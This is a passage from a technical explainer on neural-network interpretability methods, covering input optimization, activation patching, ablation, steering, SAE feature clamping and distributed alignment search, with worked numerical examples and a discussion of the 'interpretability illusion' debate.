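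The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units that people had already tried to interpret. Units tended to be easier to interpret when the gradient's direction changed less over the first few optimization steps (a correlation of −0.36 between change of direction and ease of interpretation). A second measure of simplicity showed no relationship, so the evidence for the theory is weak.

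### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

The theorems allow optimized images to be useful in practice, and experiments can test whether they are. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 323 crowdworkers. The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a unit in Inception-V1 and made two copies of each, one with a square patch placed where it reduced the unit's activation most and one with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

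Most participants could consult nine reference images for the unit. They were right 68% of the time with optimized images (67% in the detailed results for crowdworkers) and 66% to 67% of the time with alternatives such as top dataset images. Participants with no references were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Optimized images therefore gave people some information about what drives a unit, but no clear advantage over dataset examples. People did only slightly better with them than with no reference images. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct about 63% of the time. The two lead researchers, who knew the task very well, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers.

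Participants did better with optimized images than without them, so the study doesn't show that these images mislead people. Every question was about a photograph that already activated the unit strongly, so the study didn't test whether optimization can find triggers that the dataset lacks, which is one of the main reasons for using it. Zimmermann and colleagues note that patches of a fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters, and that they tested only one network. The "causal understanding" in the title refers to what changes the unit's activation, and participants weren't asked how the unit affects the output.

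### Shortcuts in text

Text optimizers often reach a target in ways the researcher did not intend. One story in ContextBench, a benchmark by Graham and colleagues, is about a young politician's healthcare plan, which experts find to be either "sound" or "rash". The task is to rewrite the middle sentence so that "rash" becomes more likely. EPO, a method that balances the target against fluency, produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." This sentence raised the probability of "rash" by evoking the skin condition.

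Graham and colleagues looked for such tricks in a random sample of 20 stories. The most common was inserting the target word, which EPO and GCG each did in eight stories. Double meanings were much rarer. EPO could also reverse a sentence's implication by adding a conjunction. When it put "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, the model's likely next word changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". Discarding every candidate that contains the target word would prevent the crudest trick but not the others.

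A shortcut of this kind differs from a fooling circuit because the model presumably uses the link between shingles and "rash" when it processes ordinary medical text. The optimized sentence is misleading only as an explanation of why the model might call a policy rash.

A shortcut can still be informative, because if a feature with an abstract label responds strongly to a simple word pattern, the label is probably wrong. Graham and colleagues found that one SAE feature had a misleading published description and fired mostly on the number "1". Prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the description activated the feature poorly, while EPO-based methods found the real trigger. In another case, the top dataset examples suggested that a feature detected recent celebrities, but prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

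### From a hypothesis to a tested claim

Geirhos and colleagues recommend input optimization for exploratory work but not for confirming a claim, and they advise combining it with other methods, including dataset examples.

This standard is reasonable because a hypothesis can come from any source as long as a later test could refute it. Several checks can provide such a test, and it makes sense to run them roughly from least to most effort.

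The easiest check is to repeat the search from several starting points, as Thompson and colleagues did with their 60 runs on one neuron. But agreement between runs isn't enough, because in a network with silent units every run produces the same input. Researchers should also compare different features. If unrelated features give nearly the same optimized input, what they share probably comes from the method or from manipulation.

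The next check is whether the theme persists when the inputs must be fluent or natural. A feature value far above any in the corpus is a warning sign that an optimized input may not reflect ordinary behaviour. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts brain activity, an optimized image activated the model's version of a face-selective brain area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. Stopping the search while the feature's value is within its ordinary range reduces the risk of producing unrepresentative inputs.

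Görgün and colleagues make optimized images more natural by matching the network's internal activations to those that real photographs produce, instead of maximizing one unit. A separate image model recognized the intended class in 67% of their images for ResNet-50, close to its 69% for real photographs and far above the 7% and 13% for two older methods. The 58 participants in their study also found the images easier to understand. However, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, warns that strong assumptions about what images look like can add content that doesn't come from the network under study, even if the image is easy to understand. A second language model could likewise add content when it rewrites an optimized prompt. The safest natural inputs are ones that people wrote or photographed for other purposes.

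Near-miss inputs, which have either the supposed trigger words or the property but not both, test the hypothesis more directly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used both kinds on SAE features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on general web text. They first took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning. This raised the activations of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That range includes small effects. In the main models, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features.

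They then tested 248 of the features that had not responded to the inserted tokens. A language model guessed what each feature detected, wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages that had activated the feature. A feature failed the first test if the text without reasoning activated it at more than half its highest value on the original passages, and the second if the paraphrases activated it at less than 5% of that value. All 248 features failed both tests. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic wording.

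The language model had up to ten rounds to find these counterexamples, so the result shows that they exist but not how common they are. To estimate an error rate, researchers should choose all the near-miss texts before looking at any feature values.

The most demanding check is to compare how the network processes optimized and ordinary inputs in its earlier layers, as Geirhos and colleagues did. In a language model, the comparison is between the earlier layers' activation vectors for an optimized prompt and those for ordinary passages that activate the same feature. It needs two baselines, one from pairs of ordinary passages that both activate the feature and one from unrelated passages. A sample of pairs is enough. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years. If the optimization method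 already matches internal activations, as in *VITAL*, high similarity in the matched layers is not independent evidence.

Blending an optimized image with a real one can also help show whether a model arrives at similar representations of them in different ways. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes optimized images that are mostly white but that a model represents much like a real target image. When the researchers gradually mixed such an image with the real one, the similarity to the target often dropped sharply before it recovered, which suggests that the model does process the two differently. But blends are themselves unusual images, so mixing two real photographs of the target would be a useful control.

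An optimized input can pass the path comparison and still lead a researcher to mislabel a unit. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic optimized image of a cow in a field would activate the same units as the photographs, so a researcher could easily mistake the grass unit for a cow detector. Testing the unit on a photograph of an empty field would reveal the mistake.

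## Changing a feature inside the model

Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by changing its value partway through a run. Much of the current practice comes from two guides. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the results depend on details of the method. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explained what different experiments provide evidence for.

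### Replacing a value or adding to it

Let h be the activation vector at one layer and token position, v the feature's direction, and p = v · h the feature's value. To replace p with another value r and leave the rest of the vector alone, the researcher computes

h′ = h + (r − p)v.

The interventions differ in where r comes from:

- Zero ablation sets r to 0.
- Mean ablation sets r to the feature's average over a dataset.
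- Resample ablation takes r from a run on another input.
- Patching also takes r from another input, which the researcher chooses because it differs in a known way.

For patching from a source input A into a target input B, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the formula as

act_B′ = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v,

where act_B is the activation vector on B. Steering ignores the current value and adds a chosen amount α of the direction:

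h′ = h + αv.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the activation vector is (2, 1) on A, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and (1, −2) on B, "The Colosseum is in". The feature values are p_A = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and p_B = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Patching from A into B gives

(1, −2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 0.4).

The value along v is now 1.68 + 0.32 = 2, as it was on A. The value along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, is still 2, as it was on B.

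Suppose also that the later layers compute the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" as y = h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of the activation vector.

| Run | Feature value | Activation vector | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | 2 | (2, 1) | 4 |
| B, unchanged | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| B, patched from A | 2 | (2.8, 0.4) | 3.6 |
| A, zero ablation | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 |
| A, mean ablation, if the average is 1.5 | 1.5 | (1.7, 0.6) | 2.9 |
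| B, steered with α = 10 | 9 | (7, 6) | 19 |

The patch produces 6.6 of the 7 points that separate the two inputs, so this feature accounts for most of the difference. Estimates of the feature's importance differ considerably between the two ablations of A. Steering has the largest effect, but only because the steering value of 10 is large here.

### What each intervention is evidence for

Ablation replaces a feature's value to test whether the model's output depends on the feature. The result depends on the replacement value, and Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that there is no consensus on which to use. Zero has no special meaning for most directions. The mean is a little more principled, but the feature may never take that value. For example, a feature that is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5. Li and Janson propose using the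 constant that harms the model's performance least.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They used each one to find the parts of a model responsible for a task, then measured how far the behaviour of those parts alone was from the full model's. A score of 0 is perfect, and a random selection of parts scored 0.75 on one task with GPT-2. Values from another input scored 0.03, means scored 0.29, and a version of Li and Janson's constants scored 0.30. However, the final evaluation also used values from other inputs, which favoured that option.

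Patching tests whether the feature's ordinary variation affects the behaviour. It uses a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour and an altered, "corrupted" prompt. Patching the feature's clean value into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the feature is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching its corrupted value into the clean run (noising) tests whether the feature is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

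Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that noising and denoising can give different results. In the first, the output needs both feature 1 and feature 2, so noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. In the second, either feature is enough, so denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works. Real models contain such backups, so a null result from noising or ablation is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

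A successful denoising test is also easy to overinterpret. In another of their examples, an early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising only the neuron restores the prediction, even though the model also needs the early component, because the neuron's clean value already includes everything the earlier layers contributed.

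Steering tests what effect a direction can have at a given strength. That strength can be very high. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15 in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Patching is usually milder, but it can also create combinations of values that don't normally occur. Suppose ordinary activation vectors fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

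### Choosing the inputs, layer and position

Patching detects only what differs between the source and the target. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same phrase in Italian locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Neither pair would reveal a feature that makes the model answer with a place name, because all three prompts call for one.

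The choice of word to change can matter just as much. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Three attention heads, which are parts of a layer that move information between token positions, copy the correct name to the output. When they changed the second "John", they found at most one of the three heads by patching. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every version of patching.

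Some earlier studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, this made certain middle layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as they did when a similar name was swapped in. Noise also seems to disrupt the model in ways that no real prompt would. On clean sentences, the three name-copying heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they gave it 26% and the other name 21%, whereas swapping the names kept the usual pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing text with the same number of tokens, so that positions in the two prompts line up.

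*MIB* pairs every test input with a fixed second input, because changing the second input can change the task. For tests of specific variables, the benchmark also excludes pairs if the model answers either input incorrectly.

Researchers rarely know the right layer and position in advance. According to *PatchLens* (2026), in practice they sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs instead of relying on one patch. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the whole residual stream, then moving to smaller parts. Researchers may need to identify a position by a description such as "the letter of the correct answer", because its number changes with the length of the question.

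Patching thousands of features takes a lot of compute, since each patch needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each feature's change in value, p_A − p_B, by the gradient of the outcome along the feature's direction. The estimates can be poor, but taking the gradient at several steps between the two inputs improves them. It makes sense to use this method to choose candidates and then patch those exactly.

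Two problems can make the results of a sweep look too precise. Some studies patch several adjacent layers at once, which can produce an effect that no single layer has. Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers in GPT-2 XL gave peaks that were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The best result from a large sweep is also partly luck. Researchers should choose the layer and position on one set of prompts and report the effect on another.

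### Measuring the change in the output

Both guides favour the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda scale it as

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. The patch in the invented example scores 6.6/7, or 0.94. Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's cancels changes that raise both logits equally, such as a general increase in the probability of names.

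Changes in probability are harder to compare because the same change in logits can shift the probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. Measuring probability can also miss features that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. Partly for this reason, the test missed an attention head known to suppress the correct name.

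The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch merely damages the model. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 8. A damaging patch might lower "Rome" to 4 and leave "Paris" at 2. The logit difference would then rise from −6 to −2, which looks like a partial recovery. Reporting the two logits separately would show that the logit for "Paris" never increased.

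Counting changed answers is easier to understand but can miss consistent partial effects. Suppose the logit difference is 3 and patching each of three features lowers it by 1.5. Patching one feature never changes the answer, patching two produces a tie, and patching all three reverses the answer. Makelov and colleagues report that patching one direction in GPT-2's residual stream reduced the logit difference by 141% on average and changed the answer in 75% of cases. A reduction of 100% brings a prompt's logit difference to zero, and a larger one makes the model prefer the other name.

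If an intervention might affect many tokens, it is useful to also measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's full output distributions. It detects changes that don't show up in the two chosen logits, including many unrelated to the claim.

### Ablating and clamping an SAE feature

An SAE's reconstruction ĥ never matches the original activation vector h exactly. If a researcher removes a feature from ĥ and compares the result with an ordinary run, the measured effect includes the reconstruction error. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by using the reconstruction as the baseline:

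effect of removing feature j = F(ĥ − zⱼdⱼ) − F(ĥ).

Here F is the rest of the model, zⱼ is the feature's value, and dⱼ is its decoder vector. The two runs differ only in whether feature j is present.

Suppose the logit difference is 5.0 in an ordinary run, 4.2 with the reconstruction and 4.0 after the ablation. The feature accounts for a drop of 0.2. Comparing the ablated run with the ordinary one would give a drop of 1.0, but 0.8 of that comes from the reconstruction, and nearly every feature would appear to matter.

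The alternative is to put the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this when they clamp a feature, which means holding its value at a chosen number α. They save the error h − ĥ, change the feature and add the error to the new reconstruction. The result simplifies to

h′ = h + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ.

If the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, the correct baseline is the ordinary run, and setting α to 0 ablates the feature. This version is usually preferable because, apart from the edit, the model works with its own activation vectors. Grant and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions differ measurably from those vectors even before a feature is removed. But the error may contain part of the concept, in which case the ablation will understate the concept's importance.

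Clamping differs from ordinary steering because the size of the change depends on the input. Clamping a feature to 100 adds 100 units of its decoder vector where the feature is off, but only 40 where its value is already 60. The encoder may not compute a value of 100 for the feature afterwards. For example, if the encoder vector is (0.6, −0.8) and the decoder vector is (1, 0), each added unit raises the value the encoder computes by only 0.6.

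### Learning a direction from its effects

The direction v can come from an SAE, from the average difference in activations between two sets of texts, or from the patching experiment itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction whose patches have a desired effect.

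DAS starts with a hypothesis about a variable the model uses. In an example from *MIB*, the variable is the carried 1 in addition. The target input is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which has none. If a patch transfers only the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. For a single direction, the procedure is:

1. Collect many pairs of inputs and work out the answer c that each patch should produce.
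2. Start with a random direction v and patch along it.
3. Adjust v by gradient descent to make the answers c more probable, without changing the model's weights.
4. Test the final direction on new pairs.

Step 3 minimizes

L(v) = −(1/N) Σ log P(cₖ | Bₖ patched from Aₖ along v),

where k runs over the N pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the answer c. For a variable that needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and patches a fixed number of the rotated coordinates. A later variant, Boundless DAS, also learns how many to patch, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes.

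Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS reached an accuracy of up to 100%, compared with 60% for the best groups of individual neurons found by brute-force search.

In a second experiment, on a language model, they found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the patched subspace consisted almost entirely of separate representations of the two words. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the variable's name correctly describes what the subspace represents.

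DAS needs stricter controls than other methods because it optimizes the effect that the researcher wants to demonstrate. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, its accuracy was no better than chance in small networks but rose above chance when the hidden layer was much larger than the input. An optimized direction can also work through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

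In *MIB*, DAS was the best method overall for locating variables, while SAE features did no better than individual neurons. In a test on Gemma-2 where the variable was the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, DAS averaged 76% across layers, selected neurons 63% and selected SAE features 54%. But for the carry variable in the same model, DAS scored 35% at its best layer, compared with 43% for neurons.

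In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which covers a competition based on *MIB*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report further gains from methods that transform the activation vector non-linearly before patching. Those gains are harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear transformation can match a network to any algorithm.

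### Controls and strength curves

One control for any of these interventions is to repeat it with random directions, moving the activation vector as far as the original intervention did. Ablating a random direction usually moves it much less. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given vector, so setting the activation vector's component along it to zero removes almost nothing. The researcher should instead shift the activation vector along the random direction by the same distance as in the real ablation. If the feature's direction were no different from a random one, the chance of its effect being larger than those of 99 random directions would be 1 in 100.

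Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, because most of them have little to do with what the model computes. Other features at equal strength, like the comparison features that Liu and Deng removed, are a harder test. Ideally, the comparison should include features with related meanings. If steering toward "French" or "Spanish" raises the probability of "oui" by the same amount, the effect isn't specific to French.

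Researchers also need to check what else the intervention changed. The BlackboxNLP competition included RAVEL, a dataset that tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. If a researcher patches Tokyo's country into a prompt about Paris, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still give its continent as Europe. General test scores are not sensitive enough to detect these side effects. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that steering could leave such a score nearly unchanged while behaviour on harmless prompts similar to the target got much worse.

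When a steered model writes whole passages, researchers also need to measure their quality. AxBench, a steering benchmark, has a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. It combines the ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. Steering that fills the text with the concept but ruins the grammar therefore scores zero.

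Testing a feature at a single strength can be misleading, so researchers should plot its effect over a range of strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped each feature at 20 strengths between 100 and 575 and generated 20 responses at each. They chose the best strength for each feature, whereas the original AxBench study had used one strength for all features. They picked the strength using some of the responses and scored it on the others, to avoid rewarding lucky choices. Many of their features performed far better than the SAE features in the original study. They had also changed how they selected and labelled features, so the choice of strength is probably only part of the reason.

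A useful curve includes negative strengths, shows the random-direction results on the same axes, and marks the range of values that the feature takes on ordinary text. A steady effect within that range is consistent with the feature having a role in normal processing. If the output barely changes until the value is three times the highest value seen on ordinary text, the experiment is evidence that the feature can influence the output, but not that it mediates the model's normal behavior. An effect that rises and then falls often means that the model has started to break down. A separate curve for fluency would help confirm this.

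## Checking whether an intervention reveals the model's own mechanism

An intervention can change the output exactly as predicted and still work through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. Conversely, ablating a feature the model relies on may change the output very little, because later components make up for the loss. Comparing the feature with random directions would not expose either problem.

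### A direction that passes the simple tests

Makelov and colleagues show how a patch can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = x · w₁, with w₁ = (1, 0, 1)

y = w₂ · h, with w₂ = (0, 2, 1)

On input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x) and the output is 0 + 0 + x = x, so the network copies its input, apparently through h₃. Like the detector in the French example, h₁ follows the input but has an outgoing weight of 0. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Like the lever, h₂ is always 0 on real inputs but can raise the output. It is a dormant direction, which means that patching in values from ordinary inputs has almost no effect, but patching in some other value would have a large one.

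Now consider the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which joins h₁ to h₂ and leaves out h₃. Its value on input x is x/√2. Patching it from another input x′ gives

(x, 0, x) + ((x′ − x)/√2) · v = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output becomes 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. For example, patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output from 1 to 5. Patching h₃ would also have produced 5.

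The patch works because h₁ differs between the two inputs, and adding a multiple of v spreads that difference over both units. This moves h₂ away from 0, although h₂ is always 0 on real inputs.

The direction also passes the other simple tests. Inputs activate it, since its value is proportional to x. Ablating it subtracts (x/2, x/2, 0) and leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output becomes −x + x = 0.

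| Test | Result for v | Result for h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Value on input x | 0.71x | x |
| Output after patching from x′ | x′ | x′ |
| Output after zero ablation | 0 | 0 |

Even the test for mediation does not reveal it. If a researcher changes the input from 1 to 5 while holding v at its old value, the hidden units become (3, −2, 5) and the output stays at 1, as it would if v carried the whole effect. But holding v constant fixes only the sum of h₁ and h₂. If the researcher holds h₁ and h₂ separately at their old values of 1 and 0, the output rises to 5 through h₃.

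A search that maximizes the effect of a patch will tend to mix the two kinds of direction equally. If v makes an angle θ with the disconnected direction, the patch moves h₂ by (x′ − x) · cos θ · sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees.

### A name task in GPT-2

In a real model, MLP layers are the place to look for such directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 hidden activations and multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on anything later, but they still vary with the text.

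Makelov and colleagues used the task in which GPT-2 reads a sentence about two people and completes it with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. The three name-copying heads, in layers 9 and 10, use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

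Makelov and colleagues used DAS, which learns a direction from the effects of patching it, to search for the name-order signal in this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested the directions on new names and sentence templates. Their main measure was the fractional decrease in the logit difference between the two names, where 100% means the two logits are equal.

| What the patch replaced | Fractional decrease | Answers changed |
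|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model give the correct name, but replacing one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the patch used only the part of the direction that can influence later layers. The disconnected part had no effect alone, which follows from the algebra. Together, the two parts had a substantial effect, as h₁ and h₂ did. Their lengths were about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture predicted by the toy calculation.

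The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same comparison, and Makelov and colleagues judge it faithful to the model's computation. They had to define "connected" differently here, because every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component. They counted as connected only the 192 dimensions that the three name-copying heads use to compute where to attend.

The −8% for the whole layer has another possible explanation. The layer might contain two directions that both carry the signal but cancel each other out. Grant and colleagues give an example in which

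y = h₁ − h₂ + h₃/2 + h₄/2,

and h₁ always equals h₂ on real inputs. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only h₂ from the second vector into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, which looks like a successful transfer. But the ordinary difference between the inputs comes entirely from h₃ and h₄.

Makelov and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in GPT-2, and a control experiment supports their view. They sampled random weights for an MLP layer, learned a direction in its hidden activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original one. Random weights can't contain anything learned about names, so the success of the original patch is poor evidence that the real layer contains such information.

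They expect the problem to be common for the same reason. An MLP layer reads the residual stream, so its hidden activations vary with any signal that passes through. Its output matrix can also write in almost any direction. Both are true whether or not the model uses the layer for the task.

Similar directions may explain why ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, can work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found interventions along single directions that closely matched ROME's edits. Without the disconnected part of the direction, these interventions almost completely failed to produce the new fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

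### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the comparison with the connected part also rejects the intended direction, h₃. In the toy network, only the component of a direction along w₂ can affect the output. For h₃, which is (0, 0, 1), this component is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and the remainder is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching h₃ from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5, but patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives only 1.8.

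The arithmetic is right, but the vector's length is only 0.45. The patching formula multiplies by the direction twice, once to read the value and once to write it back, so the effect shrinks with the square of the length. Scaling the connected part to unit length gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The two hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), whose component along this direction is 4/√5. The patch therefore adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden units, which raises the output by 3.2 + 0.8 = 4 and restores it to 5.

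Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales the parts, but they expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy. The calculation shows that rescaling removes it.

Even with rescaling, the comparison can't distinguish h₃ from the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the toy network. The connected parts of both directions point along (0, 2, 1), so both give 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the connected part of the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 for h₃. The toy network has only one output, so every direction with any influence has the same connected part up to length and sign. The comparison is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP layer has 768 outputs.

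Makelov and colleagues themselves describe the distinction in the toy network as artificial. They rotate the hidden layer to use these three axes:

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2

d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6

d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

The value along d₁ is x/√2 and its outgoing weight is √2, so d₁ now carries the whole signal. The axis d₂ is disconnected, and d₃ is dormant. Someone who saw only this version would call d₁ the mechanism, even though it is the misleading direction from before. The claim that h₃ is the real route therefore assumes that the original units are meaningful. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture.

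Wu and colleagues also interpret the GPT-2 result differently, as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the learned MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers. Their own experiments with DAS often change around 85% of answers as intended. They add that the fractional decrease can exaggerate tiny effects. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the fractional decrease is about 50%, although the probability has barely changed.

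This is a fair criticism of the measure, but the effect in GPT-2 was not tiny. The logit difference averages about 3.5 in normal runs, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would lower those odds to about 6.5 to 1. Since several components usually share a task, a researcher could reasonably take a shift of that size as evidence that the layer is involved.

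The two groups disagree less about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their direction changed about 70% of answers when applied in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Requiring an intervention to change a large share of answers would have prevented the mistake here, but it could also reject real features that supply only part of a signal.

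A threshold would not have helped in a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, and the patches often changed the answer as intended, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair, so it only had to reproduce one answer. Testing the directions on new facts would have been a better safeguard.

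Wu and colleagues also point out that ordinary inputs vary along many directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful feature can have a large disconnected part. The intended direction in the toy network is an example. The size of the disconnected part is therefore less relevant than whether the effect survives without it.

### Leaving the natural distribution

In the toy network, the natural distribution is the line (x, 0, x). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the misleading direction gives (3, 2, 1), and patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5). Neither point is on the line, so an intervention can leave the natural distribution whether or not it targets the right feature.

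Grant and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. If the natural activation vectors fill a convex region, replacing individual coordinates with values from other natural vectors is guaranteed to stay inside it only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found measurable departures from natural activations when they used SAE reconstructions, added the average difference between two conditions, or patched with a variant of DAS.

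They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. For a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding δ to h is harmless when W(h + δ) = Wh. It is also harmless for a patch to give a feature an unusual size if only the feature's sign affects what the model does.

Whether a patched vector's difference from the natural one is harmless depends on the claim. The natural vector for input 5 is (5, 0, 5). The patched vectors (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5) differ from it by (−2, 2, −4) and (−4, 0, 0). The output weights turn both differences into 0, so both are harmless to a claim about the output. But (3, 2, 1) would mislead anyone asking which hidden units carry the signal, because h₂ is active only after the patch.

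Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural vectors, or when it changes behaviour in contexts the researcher hasn't tested. They illustrate the hidden pathway with three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. The researcher calculates the average difference between the classes from two examples of each, then adds this difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B examples to turn them into class A.

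| Activation vector | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
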